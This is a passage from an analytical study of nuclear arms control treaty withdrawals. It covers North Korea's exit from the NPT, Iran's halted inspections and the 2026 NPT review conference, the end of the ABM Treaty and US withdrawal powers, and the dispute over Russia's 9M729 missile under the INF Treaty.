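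On 12 March 1993 North Korea gave three months' notice that it would withdraw from the treaty, citing a US-South Korean military exercise and accusing the IAEA of bias. On 11 June, the day before the notice would have run out, and after talks with American officials in New York, North Korea suspended its withdrawal for as long as it considered necessary.

In October 1994 North Korea and the United States signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme under IAEA monitoring, and the United States agreed to arrange for two power reactors, and for 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready. The oil arrived, often late, but nobody finished the reactors.

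The arrangement broke down in October 2002, when American officials accused North Korea of a secret programme to enrich uranium. The fuel deliveries stopped, and North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day. It argued that it had already served 89 days of the notice period in 1993 and had only one left.

The treaty has no provision for pausing a withdrawal notice. If North Korea's 1993 suspension cancelled its notice, it had to give the members a new one and wait another three months. If the January 2003 announcement counted as a proper notice, with reasons, to every member and the Security Council, those three months would have ended in April 2003. Some lawyers also doubt that a state already in breach can use the withdrawal clause to escape its duties.

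Members have avoided ruling on whether North Korea is still a party to the NPT, for practical reasons. If they accepted its withdrawal, they would concede that its duties had ended, but if they insisted that it was still a member, they would have to explain why a nuclear-armed state was breaking the treaty without being brought back into compliance. At a preparatory meeting in 2003, the chairman kept North Korea's nameplate himself so that delegates would not have to decide whether the country still had a seat. In September 2005 North Korea promised to return to the treaty at an early date, and thirteen months later it tested a nuclear weapon.

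The timing of the penalties matters more than the legal status of North Korea's withdrawal. The IAEA reported the country to the Security Council in February 2003, but the Council imposed no sanctions until after the nuclear test of October 2006, when it also demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal. North Korea had three years and nine months to turn spent reactor fuel into weapons without a UN penalty.

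A state can use its membership to prepare for leaving. North Korea delayed inspections for years, received fuel oil in return for suspending its exit, and still had its reactor and plutonium when it left the treaty in 2003. Members must give notice before leaving so that the others have time to respond, but the others were not ready to act in 2003. The notice period protects them only if it is longer than the state's breakout time (how long it needs to build a weapon once it stops complying) or if they are ready to act when the notice arrives.

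In 2009 the Security Council tried to close part of this gap with a resolution on nuclear weapons. It affirmed that a state remains responsible for breaches it committed before leaving the treaty, and encouraged exporters to reserve the right to demand their material and equipment back from a buyer that withdraws. These measures give a state more to lose by withdrawing. But a government that has decided to build a bomb is unlikely to return the equipment it needs, and North Korea had built its main reactor itself, so no exporter could demand it back.

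South Korea and Japan stayed in the treaty after North Korea left, although reasoning like that in the two-rival model, where each state looks first to its neighbour, suggests they might have left too. American protection is the most likely reason they stayed, and their restraint is some of the best evidence that alliances support the treaty.

### Iran as a member without inspections

Iran has stayed in the NPT but has stopped meeting one of the treaty's central duties. Under a 2015 agreement with six powers, it had accepted closer inspection and limits on uranium enrichment in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States left that agreement in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium to 60 per cent purity. Its power reactor at Bushehr runs on fuel enriched to 4.5 per cent, and weapons typically use about 90 per cent.

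The IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement on 12 June 2025 (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*). Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Inspectors had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant near Isfahan on the day the war began. They have never seen it, and the agency does not know exactly where it is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

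Iran suspended cooperation after the strikes, and inspectors have had no access to the bombed sites since. They last visited Bushehr on 12 to 15 September 2026. The IAEA estimates that Iran had about 441 kilograms (972 pounds) of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. That contains roughly 265 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that makes an explosion possible. The agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as enough for one weapon, so the stockpile could supply about ten. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, but have been unable to verify it for more than a year.

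Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The board found Iran in breach again in June, and on 9 September it voted 23 to 3 to report the country to the Security Council, with Russia, China and Niger opposed. In *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, Davenport and Rostampour (2026) think the Council is unlikely to act because Russia and China can veto any measure. After a similar report in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to halt some nuclear work and imposed several rounds of sanctions when Iran refused. Those sanctions lapsed under the 2015 agreement and returned in September 2025.

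Iran says it will resume inspections when conditions allow. It argues that inspectors cannot work safely while American leaders threaten new strikes, and that others could use the inspectors' findings to choose targets. China and Russia backed the first argument in a joint statement to the IAEA board in November, according to Al-Manar's *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of 'Unprovoked Aggression'*. Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, has added that the agency must first condemn the attacks. The Jewish Press editorial *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026) objects that nothing in the NPT suspends inspections until the agency makes a political statement. That is correct but does not answer the concern about targeting. Rafael Grossi, who heads the IAEA, has proposed a gradual return of inspectors, according to JNS's *IAEA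 chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026).

Iranian politicians have also talked more openly about leaving the treaty. *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (Khatiri, 2026) describes how the demand spread in October from hardliners to former ministers and senior officials. Manouchehr Mottaki, a former foreign minister, claimed all 290 members of parliament would support an exit if the new supreme leader agreed. Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, a member of parliament's national security committee, warned that leaving would look like a move towards nuclear weapons and could unite other countries against Iran. On 23 November a foreign ministry spokesman said the government had made no decision, according to RT's Russian-language site.

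Iran may be better off staying in the treaty and refusing inspections than leaving. As a member it can claim a right to enrich uranium and argue that its attackers struck facilities under IAEA safeguards. Leaving would also embarrass Russia and China, its two main supporters in the Security Council. The Russian newspaper Izvestia reported in September that neither favours an exit. But Iran has already suffered much of what a departing state would fear, including renewed UN sanctions and two rounds of airstrikes, so the threat of punishment is now a weaker deterrent against leaving.

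Other governments could see these events as a reason to leave the treaty or a reason to stay. Iran was a member when Israel and the United States bombed it, while North Korea left, armed itself and has not been attacked, so membership can look like poor protection. But the attackers were responding to how close they believed Iran was to a weapon, and leaving could have brought the strikes sooner. L'Orient Today's *Failure of UN talks on nuclear nonproliferation* reports that experts worry some states will question whether giving up nuclear weapons still serves their security. No other member had begun to withdraw by early December 2026.

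### The 2026 review conference and its critics

The dispute over Iran reached the review conference in New York, which closed on 22 May 2026. The president, the Vietnamese diplomat Do Hung Viet, cut the draft from 13 pages to eight. At midnight before the last day, he circulated a version that dropped earlier paragraphs on the Korean Peninsula and on nuclear weapons stationed in allied countries. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy 2026) reports that the only text still bracketed as disputed was a paragraph ending with the words "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons".

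American delegates insisted on naming Iran. Iranian delegates refused, and objected that Viet, the conference president, had dropped a passage condemning the attacks on their country's facilities, according to the Arms Control Association. Viet could have put the draft to the conference and forced one side to block it in public, but instead he announced that there was no consensus. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that he then sought agreement at least on strengthening the review process, but Russia, China and Iran blocked that too.

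| Review conference | Agreed final document? | Main dispute or result |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Yes | First review |
| 1980 | No | Disarmament |
| 1985 | Yes | Agreement despite Cold War tension |
| 1990 | No | Nuclear testing |
| 1995 | No, but a package of decisions | Indefinite extension |
| 2000 | Yes | 13 disarmament steps |
| 2005 | No | Agenda and earlier commitments |
| 2010 | Yes | 64-point action plan |
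| 2015 | No | Middle East zone |
| 2022 | No | Occupied nuclear plant in Ukraine |
| 2026 | No | Iran |

Analysts disagree about whether Iran caused the failure. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that a single regional issue deadlocked each of the last three conferences and concludes that the conferences should not focus on such issues. Chatham House also thinks that a meeting that needs consensus is the wrong place to judge an active crisis. The 2010 conference supports this advice. Delegates largely left Iran's compliance to other bodies, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2016), and the Security Council was negotiating new sanctions while they met. In 2026 the Council was itself divided, so there was no other forum for the dispute. Excluding regional issues would also be hard to reconcile with the bargain of 1995,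 when Arab states agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely partly because of a promise about their region.

*Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference* (Wan 2026) argues that the focus on Iran hides how weak the conference's draft already was. Kimball blames the five nuclear-weapon states, which removed every passage that would have committed them to begin disarmament negotiations or even to pursue talks urgently. The final text called only for "constructive dialogue". Most other members, however, defeated an American attempt to delete support for the test-ban treaty. BASIC argues more broadly that governments increasingly treat non-proliferation and disarmament as separate duties and enforce only the first. The US government's explanation was that some members had failed to take the Iranian threat seriously.

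Observers also disagree about whether a failed conference matters. Some point out that inspections and legal duties continue even when a conference produces no final document. Elbahtimy calls this a "self-soothing argument" and argues that a treaty's strength depends on its members' continued acceptance and investment, which repeated failure erodes. Chatham House considers the treaty's record in preventing proliferation impressive, but warns that it will become harder to justify spending political effort on it.

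The history of the conferences gives limited support to the more relaxed view. Only four of the eleven produced an agreed final document, and the treaty survived the other seven. North Korea announced its exit less than three years after the successful 2000 conference, and no member has left since the run of failures began in 2015. Because only one member has left, this shows only that a conference's outcome is a poor predictor of departures. Elbahtimy may still be right that members could stay but invest less. The Netherlands and several other states proposed holding the next review in 2030, but too few members supported the idea, so the next review will be in 2031.

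## How the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty ended by lawful notice

The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002 after serving the full notice period, without accusing Russia of a breach. The Senate had approved the treaty by 88 votes to 2 in 1972. The withdrawal clause allowed the United States to leave, but it does not explain why it wanted to.

### Why two rivals chose to stay vulnerable

In its letter submitting the treaty to President Nixon, the Department of State (1972) argued that limiting missile defences would help curb competition in offensive missiles and make nuclear war less likely. When a country builds missile defences, its rival has a reason to build more missiles to overwhelm them (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2017).

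A small missile defence can lead the other side to build many more warheads. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each side has 2,000 warheads and that a surprise attack would destroy 90 per cent of the victim's. The victim could still retaliate with 200, which is enough to deter the attack. Now suppose the attacker has 150 interceptors, each able to stop one warhead. They would make little difference against 2,000 warheads, but they would stop 150 of the 200 fired in retaliation. For 200 to get through again, 350 must survive the first strike, so the victim would need 3,500 in all, 1,500 more than it has.

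Soviet leaders did not accept this at first. When Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, argued for it to Premier Alexei Kosygin in 1967, Kosygin replied that defending one's own people was moral and that offensive weapons were the problem. The two governments agreed on limits five years later, though not only because of the theory. Krepon (2021) writes that Nixon had no real alternative, because interceptors worked badly, Congress was divided over them, and the Pentagon preferred to spend the money on offensive weapons. The treaty removed one reason for building missiles, but both sides had others and went on adding warheads.

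The treaty let each side defend two areas, its capital and one missile field, with up to 100 interceptors in each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one area. The Soviet Union kept its defences around Moscow, while the United States closed its only site, in North Dakota, within months of completing it. The treaty also banned defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers.

Radars needed separate rules because they take years to build, and a state that already had them could add interceptors quickly. New early-warning radars therefore had to stand on the edge of a country's territory and face outward, where they would be of little use for defending the interior. This lengthened the time a country would need to build a national defence if it abandoned the treaty's limits. Each side checked the other by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide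 what it was building. A joint commission handled complaints.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In 1983 American satellites detected a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and facing north-east across Soviet territory. The Soviet government claimed that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. The Reagan administration told Congress that the radar broke the treaty. The Soviet government in turn objected that the United States was replacing early-warning radars in Greenland and Britain, although the treaty barred new ones abroad. The United States answered that it was only modernising existing stations.

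The Krasnoyarsk radar would have closed a gap in Soviet early warning and was probably not the start of a national missile defence. Planners had chosen the inland site because building on the remote northern coast would have cost more, but the location plainly broke the treaty's rule on where such radars could stand. In 1987 the Soviet government let members of the US Congress visit the unfinished building. Two years later Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze agreed to dismantle the radar and admitted to the Soviet parliament that it had violated the treaty.

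The radar violation did not end the treaty while both governments still saw something to gain from it. The United States could have treated the radar as a material breach and withdrawn, but instead it told Moscow that it would not conclude a new agreement on long-range missiles until the matter was settled. Eric Edelman, a senior Pentagon official under George W. Bush, argues in a 2021 paper for CSBA, a Washington defence think tank, that the arms agreements of the late Cold War depended on the Soviet Union correcting violations like this one. It helped that satellites could confirm the radar was gone, and that Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, wanted the other agreements more than he wanted the radar.

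### Why American support fell away

In 1983 President Reagan proposed a defence, partly based in space, that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Two years later his administration announced a new reading of the treaty that allowed it to develop and test space-based defences using new technology, such as lasers, and required Soviet agreement only to deploy them. This reading was hard to reconcile with the Department of State's 1972 account, which listed developing and testing space-based systems as prohibited. Senator Sam Nunn led the opposition, and Congress withheld money for tests that the original reading ruled out.

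Most Republican politicians nevertheless came to oppose the treaty on strategic and moral grounds, according to Krepon. They objected to leaving Americans undefended on purpose. After the party won both houses of Congress in 1994, its leaders pressed for a national missile defence.

The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 weakened the case for the treaty, since the United States no longer faced a hostile superpower. Missile programmes in other countries weakened it further. In July 1998 a commission led by Donald Rumsfeld warned that North Korea or Iran could threaten the United States with long-range missiles within about five years of deciding to build them. North Korea fired a Taepodong-1 rocket over Japan the following month. The 150 interceptors in the earlier example could not stop 2,000 warheads, but they might stop all 20 fired by a small nuclear state. But Russia could not be sure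 that a defence built for the smaller threat would stay small.

Interceptors were also improving. In October 1999 an American interceptor destroyed a dummy long-range warhead in space by colliding with it. Two further attempts failed in 2000 and two succeeded in 2001. Critics pointed out that a real attacker could use better decoys than the simple ones in the tests, so the tests were weak evidence that the system would work in a war. They still changed the politics, because by 2001 the government believed it could build the defence that the treaty had denied the United States, which the country had not known how to build in 1972.

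### Talks on which defences to allow

President Clinton tried to adapt the treaty rather than leave it. The Soviet Union, the other party, no longer existed, so in September 1997 the United States signed a memorandum under which Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine would together take over the Soviet obligations.

The other difficulty was distinguishing defences against long-range missiles, which the treaty restricted, from defences against shorter-range ones, which it did not. Interceptors designed for shorter-range missiles were becoming fast enough to threaten long-range ones. The five governments agreed that an interceptor that flew at 3 kilometres a second or less was allowed if its owner never tested it against a target faster than 5 kilometres a second or with a range above 3,500 kilometres. They agreed on the same target limits for faster interceptors, but not on whether every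 such system was lawful.

The Senate never approved the memorandum, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. Clinton did not submit the 1997 agreements because Republican senators hoped to vote them down, believing that the treaty had lapsed with the Soviet Union. In 1999 he signed a law that made it US policy to deploy a national missile defence as soon as the technology allowed. His negotiators then asked Russia to amend the treaty to permit a limited system, starting in Alaska, but Russia refused. In September 2000, after the failed tests, Clinton left the decision on deployment to his successor.

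These failures show how hard the treaty was to revise. A substantive change needed Russia's consent and the votes of two-thirds of the US Senate, so 34 senators could block it, but the president turned out to be able to end the treaty alone. The ABM Treaty had no procedure for major changes comparable to the Montreal Protocol's adjustments, and its opponents had good reason to resist improvements that might have saved it.

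### Six months' notice

President Bush announced the withdrawal on 13 December 2001, three months after the attacks of 11 September. Senate Democrats had been trying to restrict funding for tests that would break the treaty, but they dropped the effort after the attacks. Krepon writes that the decision was "barely debated" inside the administration and did not hurt Bush politically at home.

In its diplomatic note, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, the United States gave two grounds for withdrawing: the Soviet Union had ceased to exist, and states and non-state groups were acquiring weapons of mass destruction, in some cases along with long-range missiles. It sent the note to Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, although the Senate had never approved the memorandum naming them as successors to the treaty.

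The note described a threat that lay mostly in the future. The September attackers had used airliners, and North Korea did not test a missile able to reach the American mainland until 2017. But the clause left Washington to judge how serious the threat was.

Russia's first reaction was mild. Putin (2001), in *Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw*, called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia, which had long been able to penetrate missile defences. In the White House's *Response to Russian Statement on U.S. ABM Treaty Withdrawal* (2001), the press secretary welcomed Putin's statement. According to the Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute, some Russian commentators were angrier and complained that Washington was dropping a partner it no longer needed now that the fighting in Afghanistan was ending.

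The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. A few days later, workers broke ground in Alaska on a missile defence site that the treaty would have prohibited, according to the reference page *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*.

Russia responded formally on 14 June 2002, the day after the American exit, by declaring that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. These missiles are an efficient way to overwhelm a defence, and Moscow had made clear that it would keep them if the United States left the ABM Treaty. START II had not taken effect, because Russia's parliament had approved it in April 2000 on condition that the US Senate accept the 1997 agreements, which the Senate never did.

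### Whether the exit caused an arms race

Supporters of the exit can point to the Moscow Treaty, which Bush and Putin signed in May 2002, while the notice period was still running. It limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads, down from the previous limit of 6,000. Edelman's CSBA paper treats the ease of those negotiations as evidence that good relations survived the exit. It attributes the later decline of arms control to causes such as nuclear and missile programmes in new countries, Putin's growing hostility, Russian violations and the rise of China.

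Critics focus on the longer-term effects. Krepon agrees that the immediate impact was negligible, since the first interceptors had technical problems and did not affect the strategic balance. But he argues that the exit began an unravelling that later leaders continued, and that Russian resentment grew when Bush planned to place interceptors in Poland. In about 2010 Russia began deploying Yars, a new land-based missile with several warheads, which START II would have forbidden. In March 2018 Putin presented new weapons, including a gliding warhead and a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and described them as a response to the American withdrawal.

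By 2017 the United States had 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, while New START allowed Russia 1,550 deployed warheads. Even if every interceptor worked, they could stop less than 3 per cent of that force, so Russia had little need to add warheads, and it did not. But with the ABM Treaty gone, no treaty limited how many interceptors the United States could build, which gave Russia a reason to develop weapons that could evade a larger defence in future. Russia's new weapons are consistent with this motive, although Soviet engineers had begun work on gliding warheads in the 1980s, in response to Reagan's missile defence programme, while the ABM Treaty was still in force. Putin also had political reasons to blame Washington.

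China was more exposed because in 2002 it had only about 20 missiles that could reach the American mainland, so even a small defence could threaten its ability to retaliate. Its arsenal has since grown to roughly 600 warheads, and Chinese officials cite American missile defence as one concern. But most of the growth came after 2019, long after the United States left the treaty. China also became much richer in those years, and it may want more warheads to deter American intervention over Taiwan.

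The end of the treaty did not set off an early race in numbers of weapons between the United States and Russia, as had been forecast. There is better evidence that it slowly affected the kinds of weapons Russia built and its willingness to accept limits, but nobody can say how much of this would have happened anyway. The loss of the treaty's limits may matter more now, because in January 2025 President Trump ordered a defence of the whole country that would include interceptors in space. The ABM Treaty would have prohibited both.

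### Who can take the United States out of a treaty

The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty but does not specify how the country may leave one. According to Galbraith (2018) in *The President's Power to Withdraw the United States from International Agreements*, practice until at least the late nineteenth century suggested that Congress or the Senate had to approve an exit. In the twentieth century, presidents increasingly acted alone.

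The courts have not settled whether a president can withdraw from a treaty alone. In December 1978 President Carter gave notice ending the defence treaty with Taiwan as part of recognizing the government in Beijing. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. A district court ruled that Carter could not withdraw alone, but an appeals court ruled that he could. In 1979 the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without deciding the question, so Carter's withdrawal stood. Four justices considered it a political question, unsuitable for judges. A fifth, Lewis Powell, thought the case premature because Congress as a body had not yet confronted the president.

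Dennis Kucinich and 31 other members of the House of Representatives sued Bush over the ABM Treaty on 11 June 2002, two days before the withdrawal took effect. As in Goldwater's case, the president won without a ruling on the merits. A federal judge dismissed the suit that December, holding that individual members could not sue over an injury to Congress as a whole and that the dispute was in any case a political question.

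Galbraith suggested several ways Congress could limit exits. For example, the Senate could approve a treaty only on condition that a president gets legislative approval before leaving it. She doubted that the Senate would do this often, because senators whose votes decide whether a treaty passes tend to be lukewarm about it and would not want to make leaving harder. She also observed that presidents had rarely withdrawn from major agreements, partly because of the damage to the country's reputation. Within three years of her article, Trump had withdrawn from the INF and Open Skies treaties.

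Before the United States left the Open Skies Treaty, Congress had passed a law requiring the administration to notify it at least 120 days before giving the other members notice of withdrawal. The administration gave that notice in May 2020 without waiting the 120 days. Justice Department lawyers later argued that the law unconstitutionally restricted the president's power to carry out treaties, and no court ruled on the question. In December 2023 Congress passed a stricter law for NATO, barring a president from leaving without a two-thirds vote in the Senate or an act of Congress. No president has tested that law.

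A legislature restrains a government from leaving a treaty only if the two disagree. Russia's parliament, for example, passed the laws Putin had requested to leave the CFE and Open Skies treaties.

### Whether Senate approval makes agreements last

A hard approval process might still make treaties more durable by screening out those with shallow support. Most US international agreements are executive agreements, which do not need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. A president makes some alone and others under authority that Congress grants by ordinary law. *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (Nyarko 2019) found that Senate-approved treaties last longer than executive agreements.

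Nyarko followed 7,966 agreements concluded between 1982 and 2012, using the State Department's annual list of treaties in force. If an agreement was on the list one year and missing the next, he counted it as ended. He identified treaties by the document number each receives when it goes to the Senate. The data contain one observation per agreement per year, 129,518 in all.

He then used survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use to compare how long patients live. It estimates the hazard, which is the chance that an agreement ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. The standard model is

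h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(xβ),

where h₀(t) is the baseline hazard for an agreement of age *t*, *x* describes its features and β measures how much each feature raises or lowers the hazard. Those features include its legal form, subject, partner country and the president who signed it. As an illustration with invented rates, if executive agreements had a hazard of 4 per cent a year and treaties 2 per cent, about 44 per cent of the executive agreements and 67 per cent of the treaties would survive 20 years.

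Nyarko interprets the difference as a sign of commitment. On this view, a president makes the effort to win over the Senate only for promises the government means to keep, and foreign partners can rely on them more. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objects that he does not account for how long the parties meant an agreement to last. Many executive agreements are short by design. The United States and Taiwan, for instance, signed four successive agreements on food exports between 1956 and 1967, and in data like Nyarko's each replacement would count as an ending although the cooperation continued. Among the 76 American agreements in Koremenos's sample, executive agreements were much more likely than treaties to have an end date. Cohen (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Julian Nyarko, "Giving the Treaty a Purpose"*, adds that agreements Congress approves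 after negotiation may last about as long as treaties. The shorter-lived ones tend to be those presidents conclude under authority granted in advance.

Koremenos's objection is serious, because the data do not separate a withdrawal from a planned expiry. START I counts as an ending, although it ran its full 15 years and expired as planned in December 2009. The study also provides little evidence about the failed treaties discussed here. The ABM Treaty predates the data. The INF, CFE and Open Skies treaties were all in force for the United States in 2012, when the data stop, so they would count as survivors. By the end of 2023, the United States had left two and suspended the third.

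## How an unresolved violation ended the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty

The United States left the INF Treaty in August 2019 on the legal ground that Russia had built and fielded a missile the treaty banned. The two governments had argued about that missile for six years without agreeing on how far it could fly. The United States had not accused Russia of any breach when leaving the ABM Treaty.

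### What each side gave up in 1987

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads and a range of 5,000 kilometres. It could reach every capital in Western Europe but not the mainland United States. European governments worried that an American president might not risk American cities to answer an attack on theirs. The US State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* describes the two-track plan that NATO adopted in late 1979. The United States would negotiate with the Soviet Union, and from December 1983 it would also station 464 cruise missiles and 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles in Western Europe.

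In November 1981 President Reagan offered to cancel the new American missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. Soviet negotiators refused, then walked out in November 1983 as the American missiles began to arrive. Four years later Mikhail Gorbachev accepted a wider version of the offer that also covered shorter-range missiles.

By then, Pershing IIs in West Germany could hit targets in the western Soviet Union within about ten minutes. Gorbachev could remove that threat by giving up missiles that endangered America's allies more than America itself. He also wanted to spend less on weapons. The Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media, a university history project, links his military cuts to an economy that could no longer support Soviet forces. Krepon writes that Gorbachev overruled his General Staff, which wanted to keep some of the missiles. For Reagan, the treaty removed the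 SS-20 threat to his allies. Like Gorbachev, he also hoped to see nuclear weapons abolished.

| Missiles | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-range (over 1,000 and up to 5,500 km), declared in 1987 | 689 | 826 |
| Shorter-range (500 to 1,000 km), declared in 1987 | 170 | 926 |
| Destroyed by mid-1991 | 846 | 1,846 |

The figures for missiles destroyed come from the reference page *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. The Soviet figure is higher than the declared total partly because the Soviet Union also had to destroy a cruise missile it had tested but never deployed.

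The ban covered missiles with either nuclear or conventional warheads, but only if they were launched from land, so a state could lawfully put the same weapon on a ship or an aircraft. The ban also applied only to the United States and the Soviet Union. Washington had insisted on this to keep British and French forces out of the talks, but it also left China free to build such missiles. After the Soviet Union broke up, the United States treated twelve of the new states as parties, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine took an active part alongside Russia.

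### The dispute over the 9M729

According to Krepon, Vladimir Putin authorised flight tests of a banned missile in about 2008. The treaty's inspection rights had ended in 2001, so American officials had to rely on satellites and other intelligence. They raised the tests with Moscow in 2013, and in July 2014 the State Department publicly found that Russia had violated its obligation "not to possess, produce, or flight-test" a banned missile, as the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* records.

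The State Department did not publicly name the missile or give its test dates, in order to protect its intelligence sources. Russian officials said they could not answer such a vague charge, although American officials said they had given Moscow the details in private. In November 2017 Washington publicly identified the missile by its Russian designation, 9M729. Russia then confirmed that the missile existed but denied that it could fly 500 kilometres.

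The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly before running out of fuel, even if nobody had ever flown it that far. A state could test a cruise missile intended for ships or aircraft from land, but only from a fixed launcher used solely for tests. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, explained how Russia had used this exception. It first flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which would have been lawful for a naval missile. It then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher, which would have been lawful for a short-range army missile. Together the tests let Russia develop a mobile land-based missile with a banned range.

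Russia in turn accused the United States of violating the treaty. Its most serious complaint concerned the Mk 41 launcher, which the United States installed at a missile defence base that opened in Romania in 2016 and planned to install at another in Poland. American warships fire Tomahawk cruise missiles from Mk 41 launchers, so Russia argued that the base in Romania could fire them too. Russian officials also claimed that armed drones met the treaty's definition of a cruise missile, and that the rockets the United States used as targets in missile defence tests were themselves banned missiles.

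The treaty's wording favoured the United States on the launchers. It banned only launcher types that had held or been tested with a banned land-based missile, and the United States maintained that neither was true of the Mk 41. But Russia had reason to worry about what the launchers could do. On 18 August 2019, sixteen days after leaving the treaty, the United States fired a land-based Tomahawk from a Mk 41 in California, and the missile flew more than 500 kilometres. The Pentagon said this launcher was set up differently from those in Romania. Russia's complaint about drones had more support in the text, which defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that flies by aerodynamic lift, with no exception for aircraft that return to base, though Russia was developing armed drones too.

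The treaty had a Special Verification Commission for disputes about compliance, and either side could call a meeting. It discussed the 9M729 in November 2016 and December 2017. But only the parties sat on the commission, so when they disagreed about the facts, nobody else could decide. The dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar had been easier to settle because satellite images showed where the radar stood, whereas satellites can't measure the fuel tank of a missile inside a launch canister.

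In January 2019 Russia showed foreign officers and journalists a 9M729 canister and a diagram of the missile, and said its maximum range was 480 kilometres. The United States and several allies refused to attend, arguing that the display could not prove the range. They were right under the treaty's definition of range, because inspectors would have needed to measure the missile's fuel capacity and engine performance, or watch it fly until its fuel ran out.

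### The complying party's dilemma

A state that keeps a treaty while its rival cheats has two poor choices. It can stay and be the only one giving up the weapons, or it can leave, which frees the violator to build them openly and may get the departing state blamed for ending the treaty.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the violator has 100 banned missiles and would build up to 400 if the treaty ended, and that each one costs the complying state 1 a year in lost security. By staying, the complying state loses 100 a year. By leaving, it would face 400 missiles, but it could build its own, worth 200 a year to it, and it would suffer blame worth 30. Its loss would then be 400 − 200 + 30 = 230, so it prefers to stay. In general, leaving pays only if

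f − B > V − v,

where *f* is the value of the complying state's own missiles, *B* is the cost of blame, *V* is the number of missiles the violator would have after the treaty ended, and *v* is the number it has already. In the example, 170 is less than 300.

Any of three changes could make leaving worthwhile. If the violator already had 300 missiles, the right-hand side would fall to 100. If the complying state's missiles were also worth 150 against a third country, the left-hand side would rise to 320. If a government did not care about blame and expected the violator to stop at 250 missiles, it would compare 200 with 150 and leave.

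The violator has a good reason to stay in the treaty, because it has the banned missiles and its rival does not. Russian officials had considered leaving. Arms Control Wonk's *How the INF Treaty died* lists a 2007 article about Sergei Ivanov, then defence minister, raising a possible exit with his American counterpart in 2005. But Russia never gave notice of withdrawal and continued to deny the violation.

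Staying in the treaty also caused political problems in the United States. Miller argues that repeated cheating leads people to question the value of arms control altogether. Arbatov reported in *An Unnoticed Crisis* (2015) that Republicans in Congress were already calling for the United States to renounce the treaty in retaliation. The Obama administration kept trying to persuade Russia to comply, partly because European allies wanted to save the treaty.

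President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty, and allied governments objected. On 4 December, NATO's foreign ministers endorsed the finding that Russia had violated it. The same day, the United States gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance, according to the US Department of Defense. Russia tried to shift the blame by proposing a UN General Assembly resolution in support of the treaty, which failed by 43 votes to 46, with 78 abstentions.

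When the 60 days ran out, the United States suspended its obligations in response to what it called a material breach. On 2 February 2019 it also gave six months' notice of withdrawal under the supreme-interests clause. Russia suspended its obligations on 4 March, and the American withdrawal took effect on 2 August.

### Cheating, China or hostility to arms control

Commentators have attributed the American exit to Russia's cheating, China's missiles and the Trump administration's dislike of arms control. These explanations predict different exit dates and different responses to offers that might have saved the treaty.

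| Explanation | When the United States would leave | What it would accept instead |
|---|---|---|
| Russian cheating | Soon after finding the violation, or once Russia fielded the missile | Verified removal of the missile |
| China's missiles | As China's force grew, whatever Russia did | A treaty that also bound China |
| Hostility to arms control | Soon after opponents of treaties took control of policy | Nothing |

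The United States stayed in the treaty for more than four years after publicly finding that Russia had violated it, so cheating alone does not explain when it left. The gap is shorter counted from early 2017, when American officials concluded that Russia had begun deploying the missile. By early 2019 they estimated that Russia had fielded nearly 100. The refused offers fit cheating as an explanation better than the timing does. At talks in Geneva in January 2019, American negotiators demanded that Russia destroy the missiles and their launchers under verification, and Russia refused. The Trump administration also stayed in New START, which it certified Russia was complying with, although that treaty was due to expire in 2021 anyway.

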